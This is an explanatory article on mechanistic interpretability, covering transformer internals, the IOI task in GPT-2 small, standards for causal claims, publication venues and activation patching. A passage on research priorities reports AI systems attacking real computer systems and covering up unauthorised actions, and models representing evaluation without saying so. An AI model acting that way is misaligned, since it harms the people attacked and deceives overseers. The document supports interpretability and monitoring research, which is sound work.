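# Research topics and evaluation standards in mechanistic interpretability

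## What is a claim about a model's internals?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine a network's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed once training ends, and its activations, which are numbers that each component computes for every input. Most of the networks they study are now language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a trained network never had source code against which researchers could check a proposed interpretation. Much of the debate in the field is about what should count as a check instead.

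### From a prompt to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of numbers for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, and every layer then reads from the stream and adds something to it. If a₁ is what the attention heads of layer 1 add and m₁ what its other half adds, a twelve-layer model ends with

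x₁₂ = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₁₂ + m₁₂

at each position. Nothing overwrites the stream. A later component can only cancel what an earlier one put there by adding its negative.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector, compares it with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one, and turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses those weights to average the value vectors from the same positions and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stressed that a head performs two separable operations. Its queries and keys determine where it copies from, and a different pair of matrices determines what it copies.

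The other half of each layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It projects the stream into a wider space, typically four times as wide, applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate, or neuron, and projects the result back. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

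Much of the literature uses the same example, a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) named indirect object identification, or IOI. Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". OpenAI released this model in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. It is tiny compared with current models, but researchers know it unusually well and still test methods on it.

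They used the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", to measure how firmly the model prefers the right name. In an invented example, "Mary" scores 15.0 and "John" 11.5, so the logit difference is 3.5. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, the model gives "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John" (e³·⁵ ≈ 33). The measure is convenient because it is linear in the residual stream, apart from the final rescaling, so the 3.5 splits into a sum of direct contributions, perhaps +1.9 from one head, −0.6 from another that pushes towards "John", and +2.2 from everything else.

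The logit difference also ignores every other word. If "the" scored 15.6 in the same invented case, the logit difference would still be 3.5, but the model's top choice would be "the". This probably explains much of the gap between two published figures for GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. The right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) had the model write a continuation and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. The model succeeded on 79.7% of 300 prompts. Both figures are correct, but an explanation of why the model favors the right name over the wrong one need not explain how often it writes the right name.

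### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a property that the model represents, for instance "this name has appeared before". In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features correspond to directions in activation space, so that the length of an activation's projection onto a feature's direction measures how strongly the property is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this as an approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures.

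Researchers define "feature" in different ways. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if its activation both predicts a concept and affects behaviour connected with it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the word for any subspace of a representation and treat what that subspace means as a separate empirical question. A direction that qualifies as a feature under the second definition may be only a candidate under the first.

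Single neurons would be the most convenient features. Some respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. Olah and colleagues described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small networks trained on synthetic data, including one that had to fit five features into two dimensions. For a simpler example, suppose three features have directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature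 is active, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative numbers to zero recovers 1, 0 and 0 exactly. If the first two are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature is recovered at half strength. Superposition therefore causes little error when features seldom occur together and much more when they often do. Whether it explains such neurons in large language models remains open. Barez and colleagues point to work in which they arose even though the network had enough neurons for all its features.

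A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections proposed to carry out some behaviour. Olah and colleagues treated features as the components and the weights between them as the connections. Wang and colleagues used larger components, whole attention heads, and proposed a circuit of 26 heads for the IOI task.

### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose GPT-2 small has just answered "Mary". A researcher might say any of the following about how it did so, and each asserts more than the one before:

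- One can read which name is repeated from an activation at the final position.
- A certain attention head affects how strongly the model prefers "Mary".
- A certain set of heads is enough, without the rest, to produce the preference.
- The model lists the names so far, strikes out any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left.

Reading information from an activation takes only observation. The researcher records the activation at the final "to" over many prompts, trains a probe to predict the repeated name, and scores the probe on prompts it has not seen. High accuracy relative to a sensible baseline shows that the activation contains the information, but not that any later part of the model uses it. The information might be a by-product of an earlier computation that determines the answer by another route.

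Joshi and colleagues use the notation of causal inference to distinguish observation from intervention. Observation concerns p(y | h), the distribution of outputs y among runs in which an activation happens to equal h. Intervention concerns p(y | do(h := h̃)), the distribution of outputs when the researcher sets the activation to h̃ and lets the rest of the model run. An activation can strongly predict the output even when changing it has no effect on the output.

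Moghadasi and Ghaderi found an example of this on the IOI task. They used a sparse autoencoder (a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary) and looked for dictionary entries that were more active when GPT-2 small failed. The strongest of the 24,576 entries was on average 56 times as active on failures as on successes, and its automatic label was about cryptographic keys. The entry responded to prompts in which John hands over "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, against 19 of the other 255. When they removed the entry's contribution from the residual stream, the model went from three correct answers on the 45 prompts to two, which is evidence against the explanation that the wrong sense of "keys" disrupts the computation.

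The feature may still be relevant, because nine other entries tracked failure almost as well and some of them may have carried the same information after this one was removed. The prompt generator drew the object at random, so the experiment does show that the wording of the input has a large causal effect on the outcome. It doesn't show how "the keys" leads to failure inside the model.

A claim that a head affects the output therefore needs an intervention on that head. One option is to ablate the head, which means replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, and then measure the logit difference again. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.1 on average (invented numbers again), while ablating other heads in the same layer changes it by 0.1, the head has an effect on these prompts, under this kind of replacement. A null result is harder to interpret,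 because ablating a component that matters a great deal can still change the output very little. Wang and colleagues found heads that start copying the name only when the usual heads are ablated.

To test whether a set of heads is sufficient, one reverses the experiment by keeping the set intact, replacing the activations of all the other heads, and measuring how much of the 3.5 remains. Barez and colleagues use "sufficient" in this demanding sense, where the circuit reproduces the behaviour alone. Joshi and colleagues also use it for a much weaker result, where intervening on a few components is enough to shift the output while the rest of the model runs as usual. Even in the demanding sense, sufficiency doesn't establish necessity or uniqueness, since if one set of heads retains 3.1 of the 3.5, another set might retain as much.

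The claim about an algorithm needs the most evidence, because it specifies intermediate steps as well as the parts involved. Wang and colleagues proposed the list-and-strike-out procedure above. A rival procedure, "output the second name in the sentence", also gives "Mary" here, but it gives the wrong name when the two names in the opening clause are swapped. Another rival, "output the name that is not the subject of the last clause", is harder to rule out. The repeated name is that subject in every IOI prompt, so this procedure and the proposed one agree on the whole dataset, and no accuracy score can distinguish them.

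Evidence from inside the model can test a claim about its algorithm. If the model works by ruling out repeated names, some activation should encode which name is repeated. Editing that activation to indicate "Mary", without changing the prompt, should shift the model's preference towards "John". Each step of the proposed algorithm needs a similar test. Olah and colleagues went further for neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1. They worked out a procedure from the weights, then set weights by hand to implement it, and got detectors that behaved much like the originals.

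Joshi and colleagues add a further level, counterfactual claims, which concern what would have happened on the same prompt if an activation had been different. They regard such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. For neural networks, this seems too pessimistic in one respect, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Their concern does apply to broader claims, such as that a head was necessary, because the answer depends on how the rest of the model is allowed to respond to the change.

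Papers often word their claims somewhat more strongly than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that 53.5% could be read as claiming more than the method supports, or 47% if stock phrases such as "the circuit" are read charitably. Language models coded the claims, agreed with one another only moderately, and treated hedged and unhedged claims the same, so the percentage is best taken as a rough measure of how often a hurried reader could be misled. The typical case is still plausible: researchers show by intervention that some heads matter, then state in the abstract what those heads "compute".

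Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that a good score on a validation test shows that an explanation is consistent with the model, but a different explanation might have scored just as well. Ruling that out requires assumptions, such as that the chosen metric captures the behaviour in question. The two IOI success rates show that this assumption can't be taken for granted. Lin and Liu found no section setting out such assumptions in any of ten well-known papers. They report the same for another 30, but the coders saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details of those papers, so this result is little evidence of what the papers contain.

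### What "mechanistic" means

Researchers do not agree on which of these claims belong to the field. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrow technical sense covers only work that explains outputs through causal mechanisms at the level of a model's intermediate representations. It excludes tests of inputs and outputs alone, and descriptions of internal structure that involve no causal method. The broad technical sense covers any research on a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers work by people from the mechanistic interpretability community, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research. Some researchers want a stricter sense that requires a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude most of the early work that made the field known.

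The cultural senses of "mechanistic interpretability" come from the term's history. Chris Olah coined it to distinguish the study of circuits from most interpretability research of the time, which used saliency maps to highlight the pixels that influenced an image classifier's prediction. The distinction made less sense in language processing, where researchers had been training probes and analysing neurons for years, sometimes with causal interventions, and had held their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. The newcomers who arrived from 2021 onwards, many of them drawn by worries about AI risk, published mainly on blogs and forums until mid-2023 and often overlooked that earlier work. The label came to indicate who had written a paper as much as what was in it. For example, Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a popular 2022 guide that counted activation patching (copying an activation from one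 run into another) as mechanistic, but not the model-editing paper it credited with the technique.

Barez and colleagues have since tried to restore a technical meaning to "mechanistic" by requiring that the work engage with model internals and make causal claims backed by interventions. By that standard, a probe is mechanistic only when someone also intervenes along the direction it found. They still cover probes at length in their survey, arguing that descriptive methods supply the targets for later interventions.

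The choice of definition affects any statement about the field's standards. Under the broad technical sense, one can ask what share of mechanistic papers test their claims with an intervention. Barez and colleagues require such a test, so by their definition every mechanistic paper has one, and papers without one are not counted.

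## Which topics do researchers pursue, and where are they published?

Most current work falls into nine areas, though the field has no official list of topics. The areas are easiest to tell apart by the questions researchers in each would ask about a single case, such as GPT-2 small preferring "Mary" to "John".

| Topic | Example question |
|---|---|
| Circuit analysis | Which attention heads and MLPs together produce the preference, and what does each pass to the next? |
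| Sparse autoencoders and their variants | Does a learned dictionary contain an entry that is active only when a name has appeared before? |
| Attention analysis | Which earlier words does a certain head copy from at the final "to", and why those? |
| Probing and steering | Can a simple classifier read the repeated name from an activation, and does adding a vector there change the answer? |
| Readable descriptions of activations | Can a second model turn the activation at "to" into an accurate English sentence? |
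| Comparison of models | After further training on dialogue, does the model still pick the name in the same way? |
| Learning dynamics | At what point in training did the preference appear, and did it appear suddenly? |
| Training-data attribution | Which training documents did most to produce it? |
| Models trained to be interpretable | Could one train a model that does the same task with few enough connections to read directly? |

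Many projects belong to several areas. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), for example, used circuit analysis to study steering. They reported in *Circuits Updates*, a bulletin of early results from the AI company Anthropic, that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. The tools also keep changing. In another issue of the bulletin, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) applied the sparse autoencoder to a whole turn of a conversation, whereas the standard version works on one token at a time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary language. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a text description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Anthropic's *HeadVis* (2026)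 is an interactive tool for examining what individual attention heads do.

### Questions about training

Most of this work takes a trained model as given, but researchers can also compare two versions of a model to see what training changed. If they train a separate dictionary on each version, the entries are hard to match up, so Anthropic proposed the crosscoder, a single dictionary trained to reconstruct the activations of both versions. Each entry has one direction in the original model and another in the new one. If the direction in the original has a length near zero, the entry may represent something that the further training added, but the sparsity penalty can also shrink a direction that both models use. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website where its interpretability team publishes research, carried preliminary notes on crosscoders in October 2024 and February 2025.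 A December 2024 note tried a different approach, fine-tuning a dictionary to follow the changes in the model.

Researchers study learning dynamics by running the same tests on copies of a model saved during training. The best-known example is induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. After "Aunt Sally … Aunt", such a head retrieves the word that followed the first "Aunt" and raises the score of "Sally". Induction heads appear suddenly during training, at about the time the model's error drops sharply, but the timing alone doesn't show that the heads cause the drop. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes a method called clamping, which goes beyond testing saved copies. Researchers hold chosen activations fixed while the model trains and see what still develops. They used it to separate the induction mechanism into three sub-circuits.

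Training-data attribution asks which documents are responsible for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues cover two quite different approaches to it. OLMoTrace, a search tool, finds the longest stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in its training data. A match shows that the model could have learned the text there, but not that the document had any effect. Gradient-based methods estimate the effect. A training step on document z with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(z), where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the model's loss on that document. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on a test prompt z′ by η times the dot product of the two gradients. A method called TracIn adds these products up over checkpoints saved during training:

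score(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓₜ(z) · ∇ℓₜ(z′)

Suppose a model has only two weights, the test prompt has the gradient (1, 3), and the learning rate is 0.01. A document with the gradient (2, 1) gives a dot product of 5, so training on it lowers the test loss by about 0.05. A document with the gradient (−3, 1) gives a dot product of 0, so training on it makes no difference, however similar its wording is to the prompt. The approximation holds only for small steps, and it uses a few checkpoints to represent the whole of training. Retraining the model without a document would measure that document's effect directly, but doing this for every document in a large model's training set would take far too much compute.

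The remaining option is to train a model that is easier to interpret. In 2022 Anthropic changed the nonlinear function inside the MLP, which increased the share of neurons that seemed to match understandable concepts. More recent methods in the survey by Barez and colleagues keep a model's features, weights or attention sparse. If training drives most of the weights to zero, each neuron has only a few connections, and a circuit may be small enough to read in full. The findings apply to the specially trained model, and an ordinary model may solve the task differently.

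### How much is published

Publication counts show that the field is growing, but their size depends heavily on the search. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. "Explainable artificial intelligence", the much broader field of explaining what AI systems do, had 934, 1,274 and 1,963 in the same years. Mechanistic interpretability grew faster from 2023 to 2024, about 2.6-fold compared with 1.5-fold, but from a very small base.

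A small change to the search terms makes a large difference to the count. When they searched for "mechanistic interpretation" together with "machine learning", the 2024 count was 5. In PubMed, a medical database, they found too many papers instead, most of them about mechanisms in medicine, including one that combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of brain tumours. For their main chart they used a third database, Scopus, included preprints, and required both "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning". Such searches miss relevant papers whose authors never use the label, such as a paper on attention heads, and none of these databases covers the blogs and forums where much of the work appears.

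The database's figure of 23 is far too low as a measure of the field's activity. In 2024, the mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, received over 140 submissions. In 2025, the workshop at NeurIPS, another main conference, drew over 600 attendees. These two figures don't give a growth rate, because one counts papers and the other counts people.

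The main conferences have also been growing quickly, so a rise in interpretability papers there doesn't necessarily mean that the topic's share has grown. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, collected 80,814 main-track papers from five conferences between 2017 and 2025. The annual total rose from 14,399 in 2024 to 19,800 in 2025, so a topic that kept the same share would have grown by about 38%.

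Their topic counts also depend heavily on how they label papers. Software picks key phrases from each paper's title and its authors' keywords, then matches the phrases to a fixed vocabulary. In 2025, 3,720 papers had a key phrase containing "language model", but only about 1,296 carried the label "large language models". A count of interpretability papers is probably at least as sensitive to labeling, since authors can describe the same experiment as work on circuits, representations or causal analysis.

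### Where it appears and who checks it

The main conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, send each submission to several reviewers, and authors can reply before the decision. BlackboxNLP, the older workshop for language researchers, also reviews its papers and publishes the full-length ones in proceedings. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) takes submissions all year. It asks reviewers to judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested, not how important the result is. In principle, this makes it a good place for replications, negative results and long surveys. One such survey is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, whose many authors include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

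Other workshops are mostly non-archival. They review submissions, usually more lightly, but publish no formal proceedings, so authors can get early comments and then submit the same paper to a conference. A workshop paper and a conference paper with different titles may therefore report the same experiment, which a reader could mistake for two pieces of evidence.

Anthropic decides what to publish on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, without prior review by a journal or conference. The site holds long papers and the monthly *Circuits Updates*, which Anthropic asks readers to treat like a few minutes of preliminary results at a lab meeting. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented the J++ lens, a tool for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers, in a short note in the October 2026 issue and a fuller post on the discussion site LessWrong. The tool's history shows how fast work moves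 outside formal publishing. The team had introduced an earlier version, the Jacobian lens, in a paper on the Thread. Another LessWrong post then described an improvement for early layers, which the J++ lens combines with Ayonrinde and Lindsey's own.

In their own tests, Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that the J++ lens reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor. They released the code, the fitted lenses and an online demonstration, so others can try to reproduce the result. Such releases can make an unreviewed post easier to check than a reviewed paper without code.

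Outsiders can't check everything this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their text descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model seemed to represent that it was being evaluated but didn't write this. They supported these findings with independent methods, and released their training code and trained versions for open models. Researchers elsewhere can therefore test the method, but neither they nor conference reviewers can repeat the audit, because they don't have Claude's activations.

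The Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research linked to LessWrong, has no peer review before publication either. Readers vote and comment afterwards, and their criticism can be detailed, but nobody has to answer it. Many posts on company sites, such as those of Anthropic and the start-up Goodfire, introduce research to a wider audience and link to the technical paper. Anthropic's *Research* page lists 35 posts under interpretability, but some announce work that is also on the Thread, so adding the two totals would count that work twice.

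Surveys collect this work with varying amounts of filtering. Barez and colleagues colour-code their representative citations to distinguish formally published work from work without peer review. Sawant and Krejčí searched preprints and Google Scholar because new work often bypasses slow journal publication. As is usual for a scoping review, they did not assess the quality of individual studies. Their review is useful for learning which tools exist, but inclusion in it is only weak evidence that a finding is right.

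### How priorities have moved

For several years, researchers mainly tried to break models down into their parts. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list eleven milestones, all from 2020 to 2023, and five of them are about discovering circuits. Sparse autoencoders then gave researchers a new set of parts to study. Anthropic applied them to a one-layer transformer in October 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024. By March 2025, Anthropic was tracing the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took to produce individual answers.

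The *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists 18 posts from January to November 2025, seven of them monthly updates. Judging by their titles and one-line summaries, three of the other eleven are mainly about the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, three about dictionaries and related tools, and two about attention. There is one each on model comparison, introspection and automated auditing. By this rough count, eight of the eleven belong to the project of breaking a model into parts and explaining how they interact. None of the eleven is mainly about learning dynamics or training-data attribution. Barez and colleagues give each of those topics a chapter, so the Thread is a poor guide to the field as a whole.

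According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), the team's main focus had historically been a long-term agenda aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". It now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its applied directions include monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on model cognition and on generalisation (how the effects of training carry over to new situations). Some of this research describes cognition at a higher level than individual components. For example, a Thread paper from April 2026 found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence its outputs.

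Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. The most general is that safety work now needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, to catch it during training and deployment, and to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Another is that developers now monitor models largely by reading their outputs and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and this will catch less if models do more of their reasoning in their activations and write less of it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

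These two results make a good case that developers need some way to monitor activations directly. They show that models can do more without writing it down, but not that models use this ability to hide something. They also don't show whether today's methods for reading activations are good enough for monitoring. A monitor needs to be tested separately, for example by measuring how many real problems it catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

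The update also points to recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such an incident want to know what the model was representing when it acted and which parts of its context drove the decision. Answering these questions requires a narrower claim than a general account of how the model works. Suppose an investigator thinks that a model attacked a real system because it represented the system as a simulation. The investigator could replay the same transcript, edit that representation and see whether the model still attacks. The result might not generalise beyond that episode, but a mistake could have serious consequences because the developer may change the model's training based on the result.

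Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two large company teams have moved in the same direction, but this does not show what university researchers are doing.

Barez and colleagues offer a broader picture. They distinguish six research orientations, which differ in their goals and assumptions more than in their methods:

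- Pragmatic interpretability looks for interventions that improve safety and measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem.
- Ambitious interpretability aims at a complete mechanistic understanding of a model.
- Developmental interpretability studies how models learn.
- Interpretability across time looks for the causes of a model's behaviours.
- Introspective interpretability has models interpret themselves.
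- Automated interpretability uses automation to make discoveries on a larger scale.

Anthropic's older agenda was ambitious in this sense, and its new priorities are largely pragmatic. One weakness of the pragmatic orientation, which Barez and colleagues list among the field's open problems, is that success on a proxy task may not carry over to the problem it stands for. For introspective work, they discuss how to validate a model's reports about itself, which need checking against other evidence. For automated work, they propose guardrails and ways to combine it with human analysis.

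A single project can fit several of these orientations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' text descriptions are partly introspective, because the system that writes them starts as a copy of the model under study. Using them in the pre-release audit was pragmatic. The researchers also gave the descriptions to AI agents investigating a misaligned model on their own, and these agents did better than agents without the descriptions. However, researchers had made that model misaligned on purpose, so they knew the right answer, which investigators of a real incident do not.

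## How do researchers test whether a component causes a behaviour?

Researchers in all six orientations eventually need evidence that some part of a model causes its behaviour. Most get it by activation patching, in which they copy an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measure how much the output changes. The method is simple, but its results are easy to misread, and much of the work from 2026 is about the ways this happens.

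### One patch, step by step

Take the IOI prompt that ends "John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". For the corrupted prompt, the researcher changes one word, so that it ends "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John". The procedure then has four steps (the numbers are invented):

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. The logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is 3.0.
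2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. The same logit difference, still "Mary" minus "John", is −1.0.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one attention head's output with the value saved in step 1. Later components compute as usual from the altered residual stream. The logit difference is now 2.0.
4. Divide the gain by the whole gap: (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0, so the patch recovered 75%.

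*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses this normalised score and repeats the patch for every head. The same steps work for an MLP, a neuron or a learned direction within an activation, though patching a learned direction has its own problems.

Several heads in a chain can each score 75%, because a late head's clean activation already reflects what earlier heads did on the clean prompt. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that the head is responsible for three quarters of the effect. The score can also fall below 0% or above 100%, as Barez and colleagues point out, and it becomes unstable when the two prompts give similar results. If the clean and corrupted values were 3.0 and 2.9, a shift of 0.2 would count as 200%.

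### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The example copies a clean activation into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. The reverse, copying a corrupted activation into a clean run, is called noising. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. "Sufficient" here means sufficient while the rest of the model is still running, which is a weaker claim than sufficient on its own.

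Noising and denoising can give opposite results. Suppose a later component needs signals from both head A and head B. Denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If either signal is enough, noising A alone does nothing, because B still works, but denoising A alone restores the behaviour. A null result from only one of the two tests is therefore weak evidence that a head is irrelevant.

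Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out exactly how much the two directions differ. In the invented example, denoising raises the logit difference by 3.0. Suppose that noising the same head lowers it from 3.0 to only 2.5, an effect of 0.5. The gap between the two effects is an interaction term:

interaction = clean − denoised − noised + corrupted = 3.0 − 2.0 − 2.5 + (−1.0) = −2.5

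The gap between a head's denoising and noising effects measures how much the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is processing. This gap can be large in practice. Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) is a name mover, one of the heads that copy the right name to the output. Over 1,000 prompt pairs, its average effect was 2.575 by denoising and 0.294 by noising, so it ranked first of the 144 heads by denoising but twelfth by noising. Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name showed the reverse pattern. All nine were in the top 26 by noising, but only one was by denoising.

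The interaction is small when the two prompts are similar and disappears when everything downstream is linear. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only exchanged the names, and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. But similar prompts can hide components. With exchanged names, noising ranked none of the circuit's four induction heads in the top 26.

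This also limits what researchers can learn from testing patching methods on toy transformers compiled from known programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negligible interactions in 99 of 129 such models, so a method can do well on them even if it handles interactions poorly.

### What to put in a component's place

Ablation, like noising, tests whether a behaviour depends on a component by replacing the component's activation, but the replacement need not come from a matched prompt. Zero ablation is easy, but zero is an arbitrary value, and setting a component's output to zero may disrupt the model if that output is normally far from zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a dataset, which keeps what is common to all the prompts and removes what varies, but the average may be a value that no prompt produces. Resampling ablation uses the activation from another real prompt.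 Each replacement is realistic on its own but carries information from the other prompt, so results vary with which prompt is drawn. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used 15 alternative prompts and found that the average removed a layer's direct contribution, though single draws differed a lot.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They gave models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked the models to judge them. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. When the model reads the true statement, the neuron's normal value of 4 is +1 on the scale, the midpoint of 3 is 0, and the false statement's value of 2 is −1. Only the midpoint removes the information about which statement the model read.

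If a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, we can rescale these values to +1 and −1. Zero ablation then sets the neuron to −3, well past the value for the false statement. If the two activations were 3.1 and 2.9, zero ablation would set it to −30. Replacing the activation with a dataset mean of 3.2 would set it to +0.2 for the first pair and +2 for the second, where it exaggerates the original signal. The experimenter thinks of all these as removing the neuron, but the intervention is different for every prompt because it depends on the activations.

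### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Barez and colleagues propose three scores for a set of components S. Let M be the average of a metric, such as the logit difference, over prompts that show the behaviour:

necessity = 1 − M(S ablated) / M(intact model)

sufficiency = M(everything except S ablated) / M(intact model)

specificity = |effect of ablating S on the target behaviour| / sum of |effect of ablating S| over the target and all control behaviours

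Suppose the intact model's logit difference is 3.0, ablating three heads lowers it by 1.8, to 1.2, and ablating everything except those heads leaves 0.9. The heads' necessity is 1 − 1.2/3.0 = 0.6 and their sufficiency is 0.9/3.0 = 0.3, so they contribute substantially to the behaviour but can't produce it alone. If ablating the three heads also shifts the scores on two control tasks by 0.3 and 0.9, their specificity is 1.8/(1.8 + 0.3 + 0.9) = 0.6.

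Specificity is the least settled of the three. It depends on which control tasks the researcher picks, and adding a task can never raise it. Summing the effects makes sense only if they are all on comparable scales. Necessity can exceed 1 if the ablated model ranks the wrong name above the right one.

Removing almost any part of a network does some harm, so a necessity of 0.6 is hard to interpret on its own. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing it with the effect of ablating random sets of the same size. In the example, a researcher might ablate 200 random sets of three heads. If this lowers the logit difference by 0.2 on average, and only two of the sets lower it by 1.8 or more, the chosen heads have an unusually large effect. This test is still fairly easy to pass, because most heads contribute little to any one task, and a single important head could be enough for a set to pass.

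Control components should match the tested components in depth as well as size. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, compared heads from the IOI circuit in layers 7 and 8 with random control heads in layers 0 to 3. They acknowledge that any difference could reflect depth as well as the heads' role. Drawing the control heads from the same layers as the circuit heads would avoid this problem.

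### Attribution patching

Patching every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs, and patching every neuron in a large model takes millions. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. In the form that *Conversations* (2025) uses, the estimate for a component with activation a is

effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇ₐM

where the gradient ∇ₐM, taken in the corrupted run, measures how fast the metric changes as the activation changes. One run on each prompt and one backward pass are enough for every component.

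The estimate is exact if the metric is linear in the activation between its corrupted and clean values, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose a later neuron adds max(0, a − 1) to the logit difference, and a is 0 in the corrupted run and 4 in the clean one. Patching in the clean value adds 3. The neuron is off at a = 0, so the gradient there is zero and so is the estimate. The gradient in the clean run is 1, which would give an estimate of 4. Averaging the gradient over many points between 0 and 4 gives about 0.75, and 0.75 × 4 is the correct 3. Integrated gradients, which some circuit-discovery methods use, is based on this averaging and requires several backward passes.

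Attribution patching is therefore a good way to make a shortlist. Barez and colleagues recommend checking such scores against measured effects, using correlation and average error. The check should include some low-scoring components, because a researcher who patches only the shortlist will miss the neuron in this example.

### How the set-up changes the answer

A patch can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list what different corruptions of the IOI prompt bring out, including these:

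| Names in the corrupted prompt (clean: John, Mary … John) | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| John, Mary … Mary | The right name and its position |
| Mary, John … Mary | The right name, with its position unchanged |
| John, Mary … Alice | Whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice, Bob … Charlie | All components relevant to the task |

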